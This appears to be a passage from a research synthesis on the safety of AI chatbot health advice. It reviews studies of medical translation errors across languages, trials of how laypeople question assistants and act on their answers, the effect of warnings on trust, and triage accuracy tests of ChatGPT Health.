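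*How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?* (Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, 2026) examined 15,555 real health conversations from histories donated by ChatGPT users in four countries. An AI judge rated 20.6% of these conversations as high-risk in Nigeria, 21.5% in India, 22.3% in Brazil and 26.3% in Pakistan. These rates are published by country, not by language, so they don't isolate the effect of language. Nigeria, whose official language is English, and Brazil, whose official language is Portuguese, had similar rates, but Nigerians asked for general health information much more often (49% of health conversations, compared with 28%). Those conversations were rarely high-risk, which lowered Nigeria's overall rate. The high-risk share also rose from GPT-3.5 through GPT-5.1 in all four countries, so higher exam scores don't ensure safer conversations.

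### Translating English documents

The most thorough recent test of medical translation by AI is *Multi-Method Validation of Large Language Model Medical Translation* (Anyaegbuna, Perez Guerrero and colleagues, March 2026). GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2 translated 22 leaflets about vaccines and cancer into eight languages. Each model then translated its own work back into English without seeing the original, and a program scored how closely the result matched the original in meaning, from 0 to 1.

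Average scores ranged from 0.92 for Gemini 3 Pro to 0.99 for Claude Opus 4.5. Haitian Creole and Tagalog, the two low-resource languages, scored about 0.95, the same as Spanish. A model might undo its own mistakes when translating the text back, so Anyaegbuna and colleagues also had different models do that step. The average score fell by only 0.001.

They also checked whether the models had left English words in place. Those words stay the same when the text is translated back into English, so a half-translated leaflet could score very well. They listed 213 English medical terms and counted how many remained in each translation. The share was 68% in Tagalog, 24% in Haitian Creole and 21% in Spanish. If leftover English inflated the scores, translations with more of it should have scored higher. In Haitian Creole they scored lower (a correlation of −0.38), and in the two low-resource languages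 combined there was almost no relationship (0.02).

This check is convincing for Haitian Creole but less so for Tagalog. The combined figure mixes Haitian Creole's clear negative correlation with a weak positive one for Tagalog (0.19), which could be due to chance. If nearly every Tagalog translation keeps about two thirds of the English terms, they all get a similar boost, which wouldn't show up in a correlation among them. Medical Tagalog uses many English words, so leftover English isn't necessarily a mistake, but some patients won't know those words.

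Professional translations scored 0.92 to 0.94 when the models translated them back into English, no better than the models' own translations. Back-translation probably favors literal wording, which is easier to turn back into English than natural phrasing. When Anyaegbuna and colleagues compared the models' translations directly with the professional ones, the match was closer in high-resource languages (0.88) than in low-resource ones (0.84). They warn that similarity scores can miss dangerous errors, such as a wrong dose or "take" in place of "do not take".

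### How often translation errors could cause harm

Studies in which people checked translated hospital instructions for serious errors found much larger differences between languages. The table combines results from three of them. The first column comes from Khoong and colleagues (2019), as reported in *A Pragmatic Assessment of Google Translate for Emergency Department Instructions* (Taira, Kreger and colleagues, 2021). The second column gives that paper's own results. The last two come from *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* (Martos, Fields and colleagues, 2025), which defines "clinically impactful" errors as those that could harm a patient or impair or delay care.

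| Language | Google Translate: potential harm (Khoong and colleagues) | Google Translate: meaning lost (Taira and colleagues) | Microsoft translator: clinically impactful errors (Martos and colleagues) | Professional translators: clinically impactful errors (Martos and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2% | 6% | 7% | 7% |
| Chinese | 8% | 18% | 52% | 20% |
| Vietnamese | – | 23% | 41% | 14% |
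| Armenian | – | 45% | – | – |
| Somali | – | – | 92% | 13% |

The rise from 8% to 52% for Chinese doesn't mean translation got worse, because the two studies used different methods. Khoong and colleagues judged sentences, while Martos and colleagues judged passages of roughly 30 to 80 words, which have more room for an error, and also counted errors that would only delay care. Comparisons within a column are more reliable, and Spanish does best in every column. Even so, a test cited in *Exploring the use of mobile translation applications* found 9 of 100 Spanish care instructions unsafe.

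Professional translators also made mistakes, so their error rate is a better baseline than perfection. Compared with the translators, Microsoft's tool had clinically impactful errors in about 2.7 times as many passages in Chinese, 3 times as many in Vietnamese and 7 times as many in Somali, but no more in Spanish. Among the worst errors, an asthma plan lost its instruction to take rescue medication and a feeding tube became a "test tube".

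These rates are probably too high for today's assistants. Google Translate and Microsoft's tool were specialized translation programs, and Martos and colleagues' hospital chose Microsoft's partly because its staff feared that a language model would invent things. *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Wu, Mackey and colleagues, 2026) tested the September 2024 versions of chatbots in Albanian, Portuguese and Vietnamese. Professional translators found potentially harmful errors from Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate but none from ChatGPT-4. But ChatGPT-4 produced only 12 translations, so its true rate of such errors could still be more than 20%.

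In a 2024 test by Brewster and colleagues, cited by Anyaegbuna and colleagues, ChatGPT and Google Translate matched professionals in Spanish and Portuguese but made significantly more clinically important errors in Haitian Creole. Newer models have probably improved, as Anyaegbuna and colleagues suggest, but their study measured similarity of meaning and didn't count harmful errors, so we don't know how many remain.

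### Drug names, emergency numbers and health systems

Some errors happen only when health advice is translated or used in another country. In Taira and colleagues' test, "ibuprofen" became "anti-tank missile" in Armenian, which a patient would surely notice. In Chinese, the blood thinner Coumadin became "soybean". A patient who needed to stop Coumadin because their level was too high would have read an instruction to stop taking soybean, and could have kept taking the drug and bled.

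A correct translation can also cause confusion. The painkiller that Americans call acetaminophen is called paracetamol in most other countries. Someone who reads about paracetamol in their own language may not realize they already have it at home under the American name, and could take a double dose. Similarly, an assistant answering in Spanish might assume the reader is in Spain and say to call 112 when the reader is in Texas and needs 911. No one knows how often assistants make either mistake. The *HealMed* grader flagged advice unsuited to the patient's circumstances, including location, in under 3% of answers, but a grader can't spot a wrong emergency number if the question doesn't say where the person is.

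Language is a poor guide to a person's health system, because a question in Spanish could come from Madrid, Buenos Aires or Houston. Bui and colleagues cite a finding by Zeng and colleagues (2025) that ChatGPT did not reliably give advice on bowel cancer screening that suited the user's country. Tests can also mark good local advice as wrong. When Dey and colleagues (2025) used OpenAI's HealthBench to grade a chatbot for women in India, the chatbot lost marks because its dietary advice didn't match a list of fish sold in the United States.

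Experts disagree about whether answers should be the same in every language. Bui and colleagues surveyed 348 professionals in Germany, Spain and the United States. Anthropologists favored adapting answers to the culture, while medical and language-technology professionals were divided. For an immigrant, the wording and examples should probably suit the reader, but the emergency number, drug names and screening schedule should match the country where the reader lives. An assistant could get much of this right by asking where the person is.

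Back-translation can hide errors of this kind. In Taira and colleagues' test, the Chinese version of "do not blow your nose" used a character that normally refers to the wind. It would probably become "blow" again when translated back, and an English-speaking nurse would see nothing wrong. Back-translation would also miss a word that is correct in Mexico but unfamiliar in Guatemala.

### Why the reader can't check the answer

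English speakers who doubt an answer can compare it with the medicine's label or a hospital website. People who can't read English can't compare a translation with its source or use back-translation, because both require reading English. They could ask a second assistant, but it might repeat the first one's mistake, since the four models' translations in Anyaegbuna and colleagues' test closely resembled one another.

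More fluent models could make the remaining errors harder to notice. As an invented example, suppose an old translator makes harmful errors in 8% of answers, and half of those errors are absurd enough for the reader to reject. A new translator makes harmful errors in only 4% of answers, but all of them sound plausible. The error rate has halved, but 4% of answers can still mislead the reader. In the earlier formula, the rise in A cancels the fall in E.

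Huang, Saha and colleagues (2025) interviewed 14 patient navigators for *Designing Beyond Language*. These navigators help Spanish speakers in the United States get care, for example by interpreting or going with them to appointments. They discussed short illustrated scenarios in which patients used AI. One said that AI translation really works only for bilingual people, who know when a word doesn't suit the context. Others had seen clients accept medical claims from social media without checking them, and expected clients to treat AI's claims the same way.

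The navigators also described barriers that better translation alone won't remove. Some clients can't read in either English or Spanish. Some Guatemalans speak a Mayan language such as Q'anjob'al but ask for a Spanish interpreter because Spanish interpreters are easier to find, and they would probably use Spanish with an assistant for a similar reason. One navigator made a flyer with a code that families could scan to hear information in Q'anjob'al, but many didn't know how to scan it. Fear of immigration enforcement makes many clients reluctant to identify themselves. The navigators thought clients would describe their symptoms to an AI but would be less willing to log in or save their chats. Such clients might also refuse to say where they live, which an assistant needs to know to give the right local advice.

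These are expectations of people who work with patients, not observations of patients using an assistant. The clients had also sought help or been referred for it, so they may face more barriers than the average Spanish speaker or have more support. Still, the interviews suggest that Spanish speakers can be at a disadvantage even when the assistant's Spanish is excellent.

### Compared with having no interpreter

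Without an AI translation, many patients would realistically get a page they can't read. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred another language received discharge instructions in it. Martos and colleagues report that a professional translation can take 90 to 120 minutes in exceptional circumstances but more often takes days, by which time a patient may have taken the wrong dose.

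Many families already find their own ways to translate health information. In *Understanding language barriers within patient portals*, Spanish-speaking caregivers put untranslated text through translation software or asked their children to explain it, and all 20 wanted the portal translated. Relatives offer little protection against errors. *Comparative Evaluation of ChatGPT, Google Translate, and UD Talk for Chinese-to-Japanese Translation* cites evidence that trained interpreters translate more accurately than family members, and a child may not know the medical words in either language. Some of the navigators' clients were also embarrassed to describe their symptoms to another person, and might find it easier to tell an assistant.

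The case for using an assistant is strongest in Spanish, where even the Microsoft tool made no more clinically impactful errors than professionals. It is weaker in Chinese, where about half of the tool's passages contained such errors. A patient who can't read English learns nothing from the original, but a wrong translation can lead them to do something dangerous that they wouldn't otherwise have done. The tool made clinically impactful errors in 92% of Somali passages, so a Somali speaker would probably have been safer without its translation. A current assistant may do much better in Somali, but confirming that would require a test that counts harmful errors.

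Most American hospitals can reach an interpreter by phone, according to Taira and colleagues. They recommend having the interpreter go through the English instructions with the patient and then asking the patient to explain them back. An assistant is a poor substitute for that conversation. It is more useful later, when the patient is at home with a question about the instructions and can't reach anyone who speaks their language.

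## How people question an assistant and judge its answer

Most experiments on assistants don't involve patients. A researcher writes the question, an expert or a program scores the answer, and nobody has to decide what to do next. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Anil, Maramba and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 24 studies of chatbots that give patients health information, all of which evaluated the accuracy of the answers. In real use, people choose what to tell the assistant, then remember or believe only some of its answer. This can affect both E, the chance that an answer contains a harmful error, and A, the chance that they act on it.

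### The Oxford trial

The most informative experiment with real people is a randomized trial from the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). It recruited 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants imagined being the patient in up to two of ten scenarios. In one, a 20-year-old student gets a sudden, very severe headache at the cinema. For each scenario, participants chose one of five responses, from self-care at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors had agreed on the best response to each scenario, and four others had listed the conditions that could plausibly explain it.

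Three of the four groups could question a language model as often as they liked. The models were GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, which was mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the National Health Service (NHS) site. Each group gave 600 responses. The researchers also gave the full scenarios to the models with no participant involved. The figures in the table are percentages.

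| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right response, given the full scenario | 64.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| Named a relevant condition, given the full scenario | 94.7 | 99.2 | 90.8 |
| Named a relevant condition while talking to a participant | 65.7 | 67.0 | 73.2 |

On their own, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average, but the people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%. The control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times those of model users, which implies a rate of about 45%. Model users chose the right response in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group.

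A relevant condition came up in about 69% of participants' conversations with the models, compared with 94.9% when the models were given the full scenario. At least half of the participants whose assistant had mentioned a relevant condition then left it out of their final answer. This second loss was larger, and testing the assistant's answers alone would not have detected it.

### What people tell the assistant

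To see what went wrong, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the first message didn't contain enough information to identify the condition. The participant mentioned more symptoms later in 7 of those 16 conversations, but not in the other 9. Thirty transcripts is a small sample, so the true share of incomplete first messages could be from about a third to 70%.

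People often left out the details that mattered most. One participant with a gallstones scenario didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came. Two others described symptoms of a brain bleed to GPT-4o in similar words, both mentioning a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Bean and colleagues treat this as inconsistency, and it may be, but only one of the two had said that the headache came on suddenly. Sudden onset is an important warning sign that a doctor would have asked about.

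Incomplete questions could seriously disadvantage people with low health literacy, who are presumably less likely to know which symptoms matter. People with limited English may know but struggle to describe them. The experiments that reword a question while keeping the medical facts the same can't detect this problem, because they supply the facts that a real patient might leave out. Suppose an assistant makes harmful errors in 1% of answers to complete questions and 5% of answers to incomplete ones, and that one group's questions are incomplete 50% of the time and another's 70%. (Only the 50% figure has any basis in data.) The groups' error rates would be 3% and 3.8%, a ratio of about 1.3, even if the assistant treated both groups identically.

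An experiment by Zada and colleagues, described in *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, also suggests that incomplete questions are a problem. They gave ChatGPT-4 open-ended questions that left out information, as people do when they try to diagnose themselves. Experts and non-experts both judged the answer correct in only 31% of 94 cases. The two groups agreed on just 34%. If that figure counts all the answers on which they gave the same verdict, they disagreed on about two thirds, so the non-experts' judgment was a very poor guide to the experts'.

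People also ask leading questions. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested how much these change the answer. They gave eight models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, summaries of clinical trials and asked about the same treatment in opposite ways, such as "Does X work for Y?" and "Does X not work for Y?" Another model then judged what each answer implied about the treatment's effect. The two answers agreed 72.0% of the time, compared with 76.2% when the researchers asked the same question twice. Leading questions therefore raised the rate of disagreement only from about 24% to 28%. Some of the disagreements were also mild, such as when one answer implied that the treatment helps and the other that the evidence is uncertain.

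The effect was larger in longer conversations, where the simulated patient went on to mention a friend's experience, ask for reassurance and thank the model. Opposite framings raised disagreement in these conversations from 21.6% to 29.3%. This is more worrying than the result for single questions, because someone who is anxious or already has a theory may well keep pressing.

Yun and colleagues expected leading questions to have more effect in plain language than in technical language, but found no significant difference. This is mildly reassuring for people with low health literacy, though the comparison covered only two types of question. The models also received the same trial summaries for both wordings, whereas an assistant that searches the web may find worse sources for a vaguer question. For example, the plain version of one question replaced "adjuvant radiotherapy and/or chemotherapy"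 with "treatment after surgery", which could mean many other things.

Some groups may ask more leading questions than others, even if such a question does the same damage whoever asks it. People who have a mistaken belief about their illness tend to include it in their questions. Yun and colleagues cite Zhu and colleagues (2025), who found that top models corrected the false assumptions in questions about cancer less than half the time. If people with low health literacy have more mistaken beliefs, as seems likely, they will more often get an answer that leaves the mistake uncorrected. But Yun and colleagues wrote their questions from templates, so their results can't show how often each group asks leading questions.

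### What comes back

The answers in the Oxford trial were often hard to use. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34.0% of these were on the doctors' lists. In two of the 30 transcripts, the model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones when the participant gave more details. In two others, it focused on a minor detail, such as a mention of Saudi Arabia. One model gave a British participant a partial American phone number to call and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

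An answer can also contain the right advice alongside advice for a different situation. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of models' advice on how urgently patients need care, calls this a problem of mixed action signals. A long answer to a vague question about symptoms might include tips for home care, a list of emergency signs and several follow-up questions. All of it could be medically correct, but the reader has to work out which part applies. In one of the benchmark's examples, the symptoms might need emergency care if the user also had weakness on one side of the body, but only self-care if the user had skipped a meal and recovered quickly. It would often be better to ask about such details first and briefly explain what to do if the symptoms get worse.

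An answer that leaves nothing out would probably do well on a checklist, but it could be harder to use for someone who reads slowly or doesn't know what "one-sided weakness" looks like. Assistants may therefore need to ask more questions and give shorter answers. Answers that omit a dose or a warning sign need almost the opposite remedy, but an assistant can address both problems by asking first and then giving the essential advice for that person's situation.

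### What people take away

Participants in the Oxford trial did only slightly better at choosing among the models' suggestions than if they had picked at random. Of the conditions they named in their final answers, 38.7% were on the doctors' lists, compared with 34.0% of the conditions the models had suggested.

In this trial, ignoring good suggestions was a bigger problem than believing bad ones, at least for naming conditions. A response counted as correct if it named any condition on the answer list, so participants who copied down everything the assistant suggested would have been right about 69% of the time, twice as often as they were. This partly reflects the scoring rule, which rewards naming many conditions. Copying the suggestions also wouldn't have told participants whether to call an ambulance.

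The choice of response matters more for harm, and the assistants made little difference to it. Participants in all four groups, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was. People using GPT-4o and Llama 3 chose slightly more urgent care than the control group did, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. So the trial found a lot of under-triage but no sign that the assistants added to it on average. The average could be the same, though, if the assistants helped people who knew what to ask and misled people who didn't.

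The control group also had a good alternative to an assistant. Their comments suggest that those who searched online often ended up on the NHS website, which many British people know and trust. People who don't know of such a site, or can't read it, might do worse with a search engine than the control group did, and an assistant could then compare better.

A smaller German experiment tested how people use health advice when they don't have to describe the symptoms to the assistant themselves. In March 2024, researchers gave 600 people a real patient's description of their symptoms and asked whether it called for emergency care, a doctor or self-care. The participants answered again after seeing advice from either ChatGPT or a symptom checker called Ada, based on the full description the researchers had entered. Their accuracy barely changed with ChatGPT (54.8% before and 54.2% after), but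 rose from 53.2% to 64.5% with Ada. So better questions alone might not be enough to make an assistant useful, because the advice itself and how people use it also matter.

This experiment also gives a rough idea of how often people follow wrong advice. Of the 36 participants whose first answer was right and who then saw wrong advice from ChatGPT, 14 (39%) switched to a wrong answer. With Ada, 8 of 29 (28%) did. These percentages are close to what A measures, but the samples are so small that the true rate for ChatGPT could be anywhere from about 25% to 55%. The percentages also leave out people whose first answer was wrong and who saw advice that confirmed it. Participants were also reading about a stranger's lump, which is different from finding one themselves.

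Some of that wrong advice would have been harmless, because much of it was probably over-triage. After seeing ChatGPT's advice, 50 people changed how urgent they thought the case was, and 39 of them chose more urgent care. In interviews with 24 other people, the researchers found that those who felt overwhelmed or confused by an answer tended to choose urgent care to be safe. Confusion may therefore protect people with low health literacy from some kinds of injury, as long as they can afford urgent care.

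### Education and English in the trials

Before the experiment, participants in the Oxford trial reported their education, fluency in English, internet habits, medical expertise and experience with language models. The main article gives no results by education or fluency, and reports its tests of these variables in a supplement. The data are public, so other researchers could look for differences between groups.

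Even a detailed comparison couldn't answer the question for the people most at risk. Everyone in the trial spoke English and had signed up to an online research panel, which requires a fair amount of reading and typing. The sample matched the British population on broad demographics, but a person with little schooling who takes online surveys is probably not typical of people with little schooling. The trial also didn't test participants' health literacy. If it found no gap by education, that might only mean the people who struggle most weren't in the sample.

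Researchers also can't easily fill this gap with simulated patients. Bean and colleagues repeated their experiment with GPT-4o playing the participants. These simulated participants chose the right response 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than the real ones. Across scenarios, their scores were only weakly related to real participants' scores for choosing a response, and unrelated for naming conditions. There is little reason to trust a model's imitation of someone with low health literacy if it can't imitate an average British adult.

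A much larger trial in China, *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, might help. According to its entry on ClinicalTrials.Veeva, 6,360 adults each read one of 48 short cases, gave a first opinion, and answered again after using either DeepSeek or a search engine. The researchers also tested 33 experienced doctors and four models on the same cases. A copy of the registry record in AI Analytics lists the dates as April 27 to July 1, 2025. The models are newer than Oxford's, and the before-and-after design makes it possible to measure directly how often people change a right answer to a wrong one. But the registry entry contains no results or mention of a comparison by education or health literacy.

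The trial's selection rules also make it less useful for this purpose. It admitted only people with a record of high-quality answers on a survey platform, and it excluded those who gave answers such as "don't know". This probably removed many of the people who found the task hardest. It also excluded anyone who took less than 360 seconds in the DeepSeek group, but the cutoff in the search group was 180 seconds. Using a chatbot may take longer, but someone who rushed through in 200 seconds would count in the search group and not in the DeepSeek group, which could make DeepSeek look better than it is.

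Other research mostly studies people and machines separately. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (2025) is a systematic review of 19 studies of how well each of the three judges the urgency of symptoms. Ding and Wang (2026) report in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (AI)–Assisted Self-Diagnosis and the Patient-Physician Relationship* that the review found language models were moderately accurate and recommended evaluating them for particular uses and groups of users. Few researchers have followed this sensible advice so far.

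### Whether low health literacy means following more bad advice

In 2015, Diviani and colleagues reviewed research on how people judge health information online. They found that people with low health literacy were worse at evaluating the information and also trusted it less. The evidence was inconclusive on whether they rated its quality differently or used different criteria to judge it. Difficulty spotting wrong answers would seem to make people with low health literacy follow more of them, but their lower trust may reduce that effect.

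Spotting more errors makes people less likely to act on harmful advice, while being more willing to follow advice makes them more likely to. As a hypothetical example, suppose that people with high health literacy spot 40% of harmful errors and act on 70% of those they miss, while people with low health literacy spot 20% and act on 50% of those they miss. The first group would act on 42% of harmful errors and the second on 40%. Two groups can therefore differ substantially in how well they spot errors but differ little in how often they act on them.

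This lower trust in websites may not carry over to assistants. A search engine returns a list of sites, and a wary reader can look at who runs each one, or give up. An assistant gives one fluent answer, often with fewer signs of where it came from. *Evolving Health Information–Seeking Behavior in the Context of Google AI Overviews* reports a survey of 2,002 US adults, which found that people considered language models less useful and relevant than search engines but more human and less biased. Someone who distrusts websites because they are confusing or want to sell something could easily trust an assistant more.

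The best recent evidence on who trusts assistants concerns knowledge of AI, not health literacy. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026) surveyed 500 US adults as part of an experiment and tested their knowledge of AI with two questions, one about what a language model is and one about how to treat the information it gives. Among participants who saw only a standard disclaimer, those who knew least about AI trusted it most with their health and were the most confident that they knew when to rely on it.

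If people with low health literacy also know less about AI, this would raise their A. Some overlap is plausible, but it is probably far from complete, since many doctors know little about language models and many young people with little medical knowledge use them all day. We can't learn much from this sample about people with little education, because more than half of the participants had at least a bachelor's degree and at most 8 of the 500 had not finished high school.

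Asking people how well they use an assistant doesn't show whether they judge its answers correctly. Ding and Wang surveyed 546 Chinese adults who had used AI to interpret symptoms and had seen a health professional in the previous six months. Those who rated the AI's explanations highly were more likely to say that it helped them judge their symptoms sensibly. Ding and Wang call this "calibrated illness appraisal", but they didn't check whether the judgments were right, and people who trust a bad answer would also say that it helped.

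The evidence doesn't support a confident claim that people with low health literacy act on more of an assistant's errors. The earlier invented example used an A of 60% for the disadvantaged group and 50% for everyone else. A gap like that is possible, but so is no difference, or a small one in the other direction. There is a better case that low health literacy leads to more incomplete questions, and so to more bad answers. A direct study of whether people act on errors would recruit them in clinics instead of online, measure their health literacy with a proper test, show them some wrong answers, and record what they decide to do.

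Health literacy could also matter when the answer is right. If an assistant correctly says that a symptom needs emergency care, but the reader misses this among the other advice, the reader may be harmed. The formula for burden per person doesn't count that harm, because the answer contained no error. The Oxford trial suggests that readers often miss correct information, since at least half of the participants dropped a relevant condition that the assistant had mentioned. The formula probably misses a larger part of the harm among people who find the answers hard to read.

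### What warnings do

Assistants usually carry a short disclaimer such as "AI can make mistakes". Zhou, Tu and colleagues tested whether a more detailed warning works better. Some participants saw only the disclaimer, while the rest first read cards about either the general or the health-specific risks of language models, each with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Some participants also got an explanation of how the models work. Everybody then read the same five conversations about health and answered questions about their trust.

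The cards lowered average trust from 3.13 to 2.73 on a five-point scale, a moderate effect (0.45 standard deviations). Cards about health lowered trust more than general cards did. The explanations of how models work had no clear effect. The cards also did not make people more confident about when to rely on an assistant. Their confidence averaged 3.85 with the cards and 3.97 without. In their comments, many participants said they should verify important information, but few said what they would check or how.

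Trust fell most among people who knew least about AI, which brought them closer to everyone else. Their confidence also fell, while it rose among people who knew more. Zhou, Tu and colleagues see this as a sign that warnings can correct misplaced trust. They may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because they planned 15 tests of whether the effect differed between kinds of people. With that many tests, about one would come out significant by chance. The result for confidence (p = 0.001) would survive a correction for this, but the result for trust (p = 0.033) wouldn't.

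A warning that makes people doubt everything an assistant says can also do harm, because it stops them from following good advice as well as bad. Suppose a warning made everyone in the two invented groups from the start a fifth less likely to act on any answer. In group A, where people had other sources of advice, the net harm would fall from 0.01 to 0.008 events per person per year. In group B, where people had no other sources, errors would cause a fifth less harm, but good answers would also prevent a fifth less, so the net benefit would fall from about 0.014 to 0.011.

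A better warning would make people doubt the bad answers more than the good ones. It could tell people that the assistant hasn't been told how suddenly the pain started, and that a sudden, severe headache needs emergency care regardless of the rest of the answer. This is much easier to follow than "verify important information", and it shows people which detail they may have left out of their question. Zhou, Tu and colleagues similarly suggest linking each risk to a specific action, but haven't yet tested whether that changes what people do.

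### Confident users

Education doesn't reliably protect people from an assistant's errors, and sometimes it gives them the confidence to do something dangerous. In 2025, three doctors published the case of a 60-year-old man who had poisoned himself with bromide after consulting ChatGPT. He had studied nutrition in college, read about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride), and decided to remove chloride from his diet. For three months he replaced his salt with sodium bromide bought online. He came to the hospital convinced that his neighbor was poisoning him, and soon began to hallucinate.

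The doctors didn't have his conversation with ChatGPT, so we don't know exactly what he asked. When they asked an older version what could replace chloride, its answer included bromide, with no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. Bromide can replace chloride for some purposes, such as cleaning. So the man, who knew more about nutrition than most people do, probably asked an incomplete question and got a bad answer. A person with less education might have asked whether salt was bad for them, been told to eat less of it, and come to no harm.

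The doctors published this case because it was so unusual, and one case can't show that educated people take more risks. But there are other signs that confidence doesn't always match skill. In the Oxford trial, people who used GPT-4o chose the right response no more often than the control group and were worse at naming relevant conditions, yet they were more likely to recommend language models for medical purposes. In the warnings experiment, one participant wasn't worried about their own use because they already knew the risks, but was concerned about other people. Another thought the examples of bad answers were unlike their own experience because "I pay $20 a month for Chat GPT".

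Confident people can also encounter fewer assistant errors. In the German interviews, participants who felt sure about a symptom tended to decide for themselves without looking anything up. This lowers Q, the number of questions they ask, but leaves them exposed to their own mistakes, which an assistant might have corrected. When they do ask, it may be to confirm an existing plan, when a leading question and a long conversation are most likely to distort the answer. Better-educated people also use assistants for health more than others do, so they could account for a large share of the harm even if each of their questions is somewhat safer.

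## What happens when no clinician is within reach

Poor access to clinicians makes an assistant's errors more dangerous, because nobody catches them in time, but it also makes good answers more valuable, because people have worse alternatives. Which effect is larger depends on how good the advice is when the problem is serious, and on what people would have done without it.

### Who sees a clinician afterwards

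In KFF's March poll, 42% of those who had asked AI about their physical health did not follow up with a doctor or other provider, and 58% of those who had asked about mental health did not follow up with a professional. The margins of error are 6 and 8 percentage points, respectively.

Neither figure directly estimates U, the chance that nobody corrects a harmful error in time. Many of the questions never needed a clinician, so 42% may overstate the loss of protection. But a wrong answer can also stop people from following up if it leads them to think a dangerous symptom can wait. More than half of the people who asked about physical health (16% of all adults, compared with 29% who asked) had wanted help deciding whether to seek care. A visit two weeks later would also count as following up, although it could come too late.

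KFF breaks down follow-up by age but not by insurance or income. Among adults under 30, 36% had asked about physical health and 21% had asked and not followed up, so about 58% of those who asked did not follow up. By the same calculation, the share among older adults was a bit under 40%. Young users were also much more likely to lack a regular provider, which is consistent with poor access preventing follow-up, but they are also healthier and may have needed a doctor less. For mental health, young users were no less likely to follow up than users in general.

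Uninsured adults are about twice as likely as insured adults to ask AI about mental health. If both groups followed up with a professional at the same rate, about 17% of all uninsured adults would have asked AI and then seen no professional, compared with 8% of insured adults. The real gap is probably larger because therapy is expensive without insurance, but the poll included few uninsured people.

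The West Health–Gallup survey of more than 5,500 adults in late 2025 (HealthDay, 2026) has better evidence on income. Of those who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, 14% said they couldn't pay for a doctor's visit. West Health's *Millions of Americans Now Consult AI* (2026) reports this reason for 32% of people earning under $24,000 a year and 2% of those earning $180,000 or more. Presumably few of those who couldn't pay saw a doctor soon afterwards.

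People who can see a clinician sometimes choose not to, and lose the protection that access gives them. Gallup found that 14% of recent users had skipped a visit to a provider because of what AI told them. West Health-Gallup's *Avoided healthcare visit due to AI-generated healthcare information (last 30 days)* shows that the question was about a provider "you otherwise would have seen", so it leaves out people who had no provider to see. FOX 29's *AI shaping our health care decisions* puts the total at 14 million people. But West Health counts about 66 million users, and 14% of them is about 9 million, so the larger figure may cover a wider group. Some of the skipped visits were surely unnecessary. In the Gallup survey, 22% also said that AI had helped them identify a problem sooner.

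People who don't see a clinician may also never find out that an answer was wrong. Nearly all chatbot health users find the information helpful, according to Pew Research Center, but so would someone who doesn't yet know that a diagnosis was missed. NORC reports slightly higher trust in AI among people without regular access to care. If they also act on more of its answers, both their A and their U are higher.

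### How delay turns an error into an injury

Diabetic ketoacidosis (DKA) shows why time matters. A person with too little insulin starts to burn fat for energy, and acids build up in the blood. Early on, they may only be thirsty and a little sick. Even mild DKA is an emergency, because without treatment it can become severe and kill them, sometimes within a day or two.

In a hypothetical example, an illness causes lasting injury in 2% of people treated the same day, 5% of those treated a day later and 20% of those treated three days later. An assistant wrongly tells two people to see a doctor soon instead of going to hospital. One gets an appointment the next day, and the doctor sends her to the emergency room. The other can't find an appointment and goes to hospital three days later, when he can hardly stand. The same error raised her risk of lasting injury by 3 percentage points and his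 by 18.

### The ChatGPT Health test

*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) is the most widely reported test of how assistants handle urgent problems. The researchers questioned ChatGPT Health, the health section of ChatGPT, from January 9 to 11, 2026, starting two days after its launch. They wrote two versions of each of 30 medical scenarios, one with only symptoms and medical history and the other with added measurements such as vital signs and lab results.

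Each of these 60 vignettes appeared in 16 conditions, one for every combination of four details about the patient. The patient was a man or a woman, and either Black or of unstated race, which the researchers treated as White. In half of the conditions, family or friends had played down the symptoms. In half, the prompt mentioned a barrier to care, such as a lack of insurance or transportation, according to Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage*. In each of the resulting 960 responses, ChatGPT Health had to pick one of four levels of urgency without asking any questions.

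Three physicians had already set the right level using clinical guidelines. The table shows the results for the half of the vignettes that had a single right answer.

| Right advice | Responses | Correct | Not urgent enough | Too urgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor at home | 128 | 35.2% | – | 64.8% |
| See a doctor in the next few weeks | 128 | 93.0% | 6.2% | 0.8% |
| See a doctor within 24–48 hours | 160 | 76.9% | 1.2% | 21.9% |
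| Go to the emergency room now | 64 | 48.4% | 51.6% | – |

Over-triage was almost three times as common as under-triage overall (119 responses versus 43). In the other 30 vignettes, where either of two neighboring levels was acceptable, only 3 of 480 responses were less urgent than the physicians' minimum.

### Where the 52% comes from

News reports focused on the last row of the table. Healthcare Brew (2026), for example, wrote that the chatbot failed to send users to the emergency room in 52% of the cases that needed it. That figure is 33 of 64 responses, all from just two scenarios.

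| Emergency | Responses | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack, with measurements | 16 | 13 |
| Asthma attack, symptoms only | 16 | 15 |
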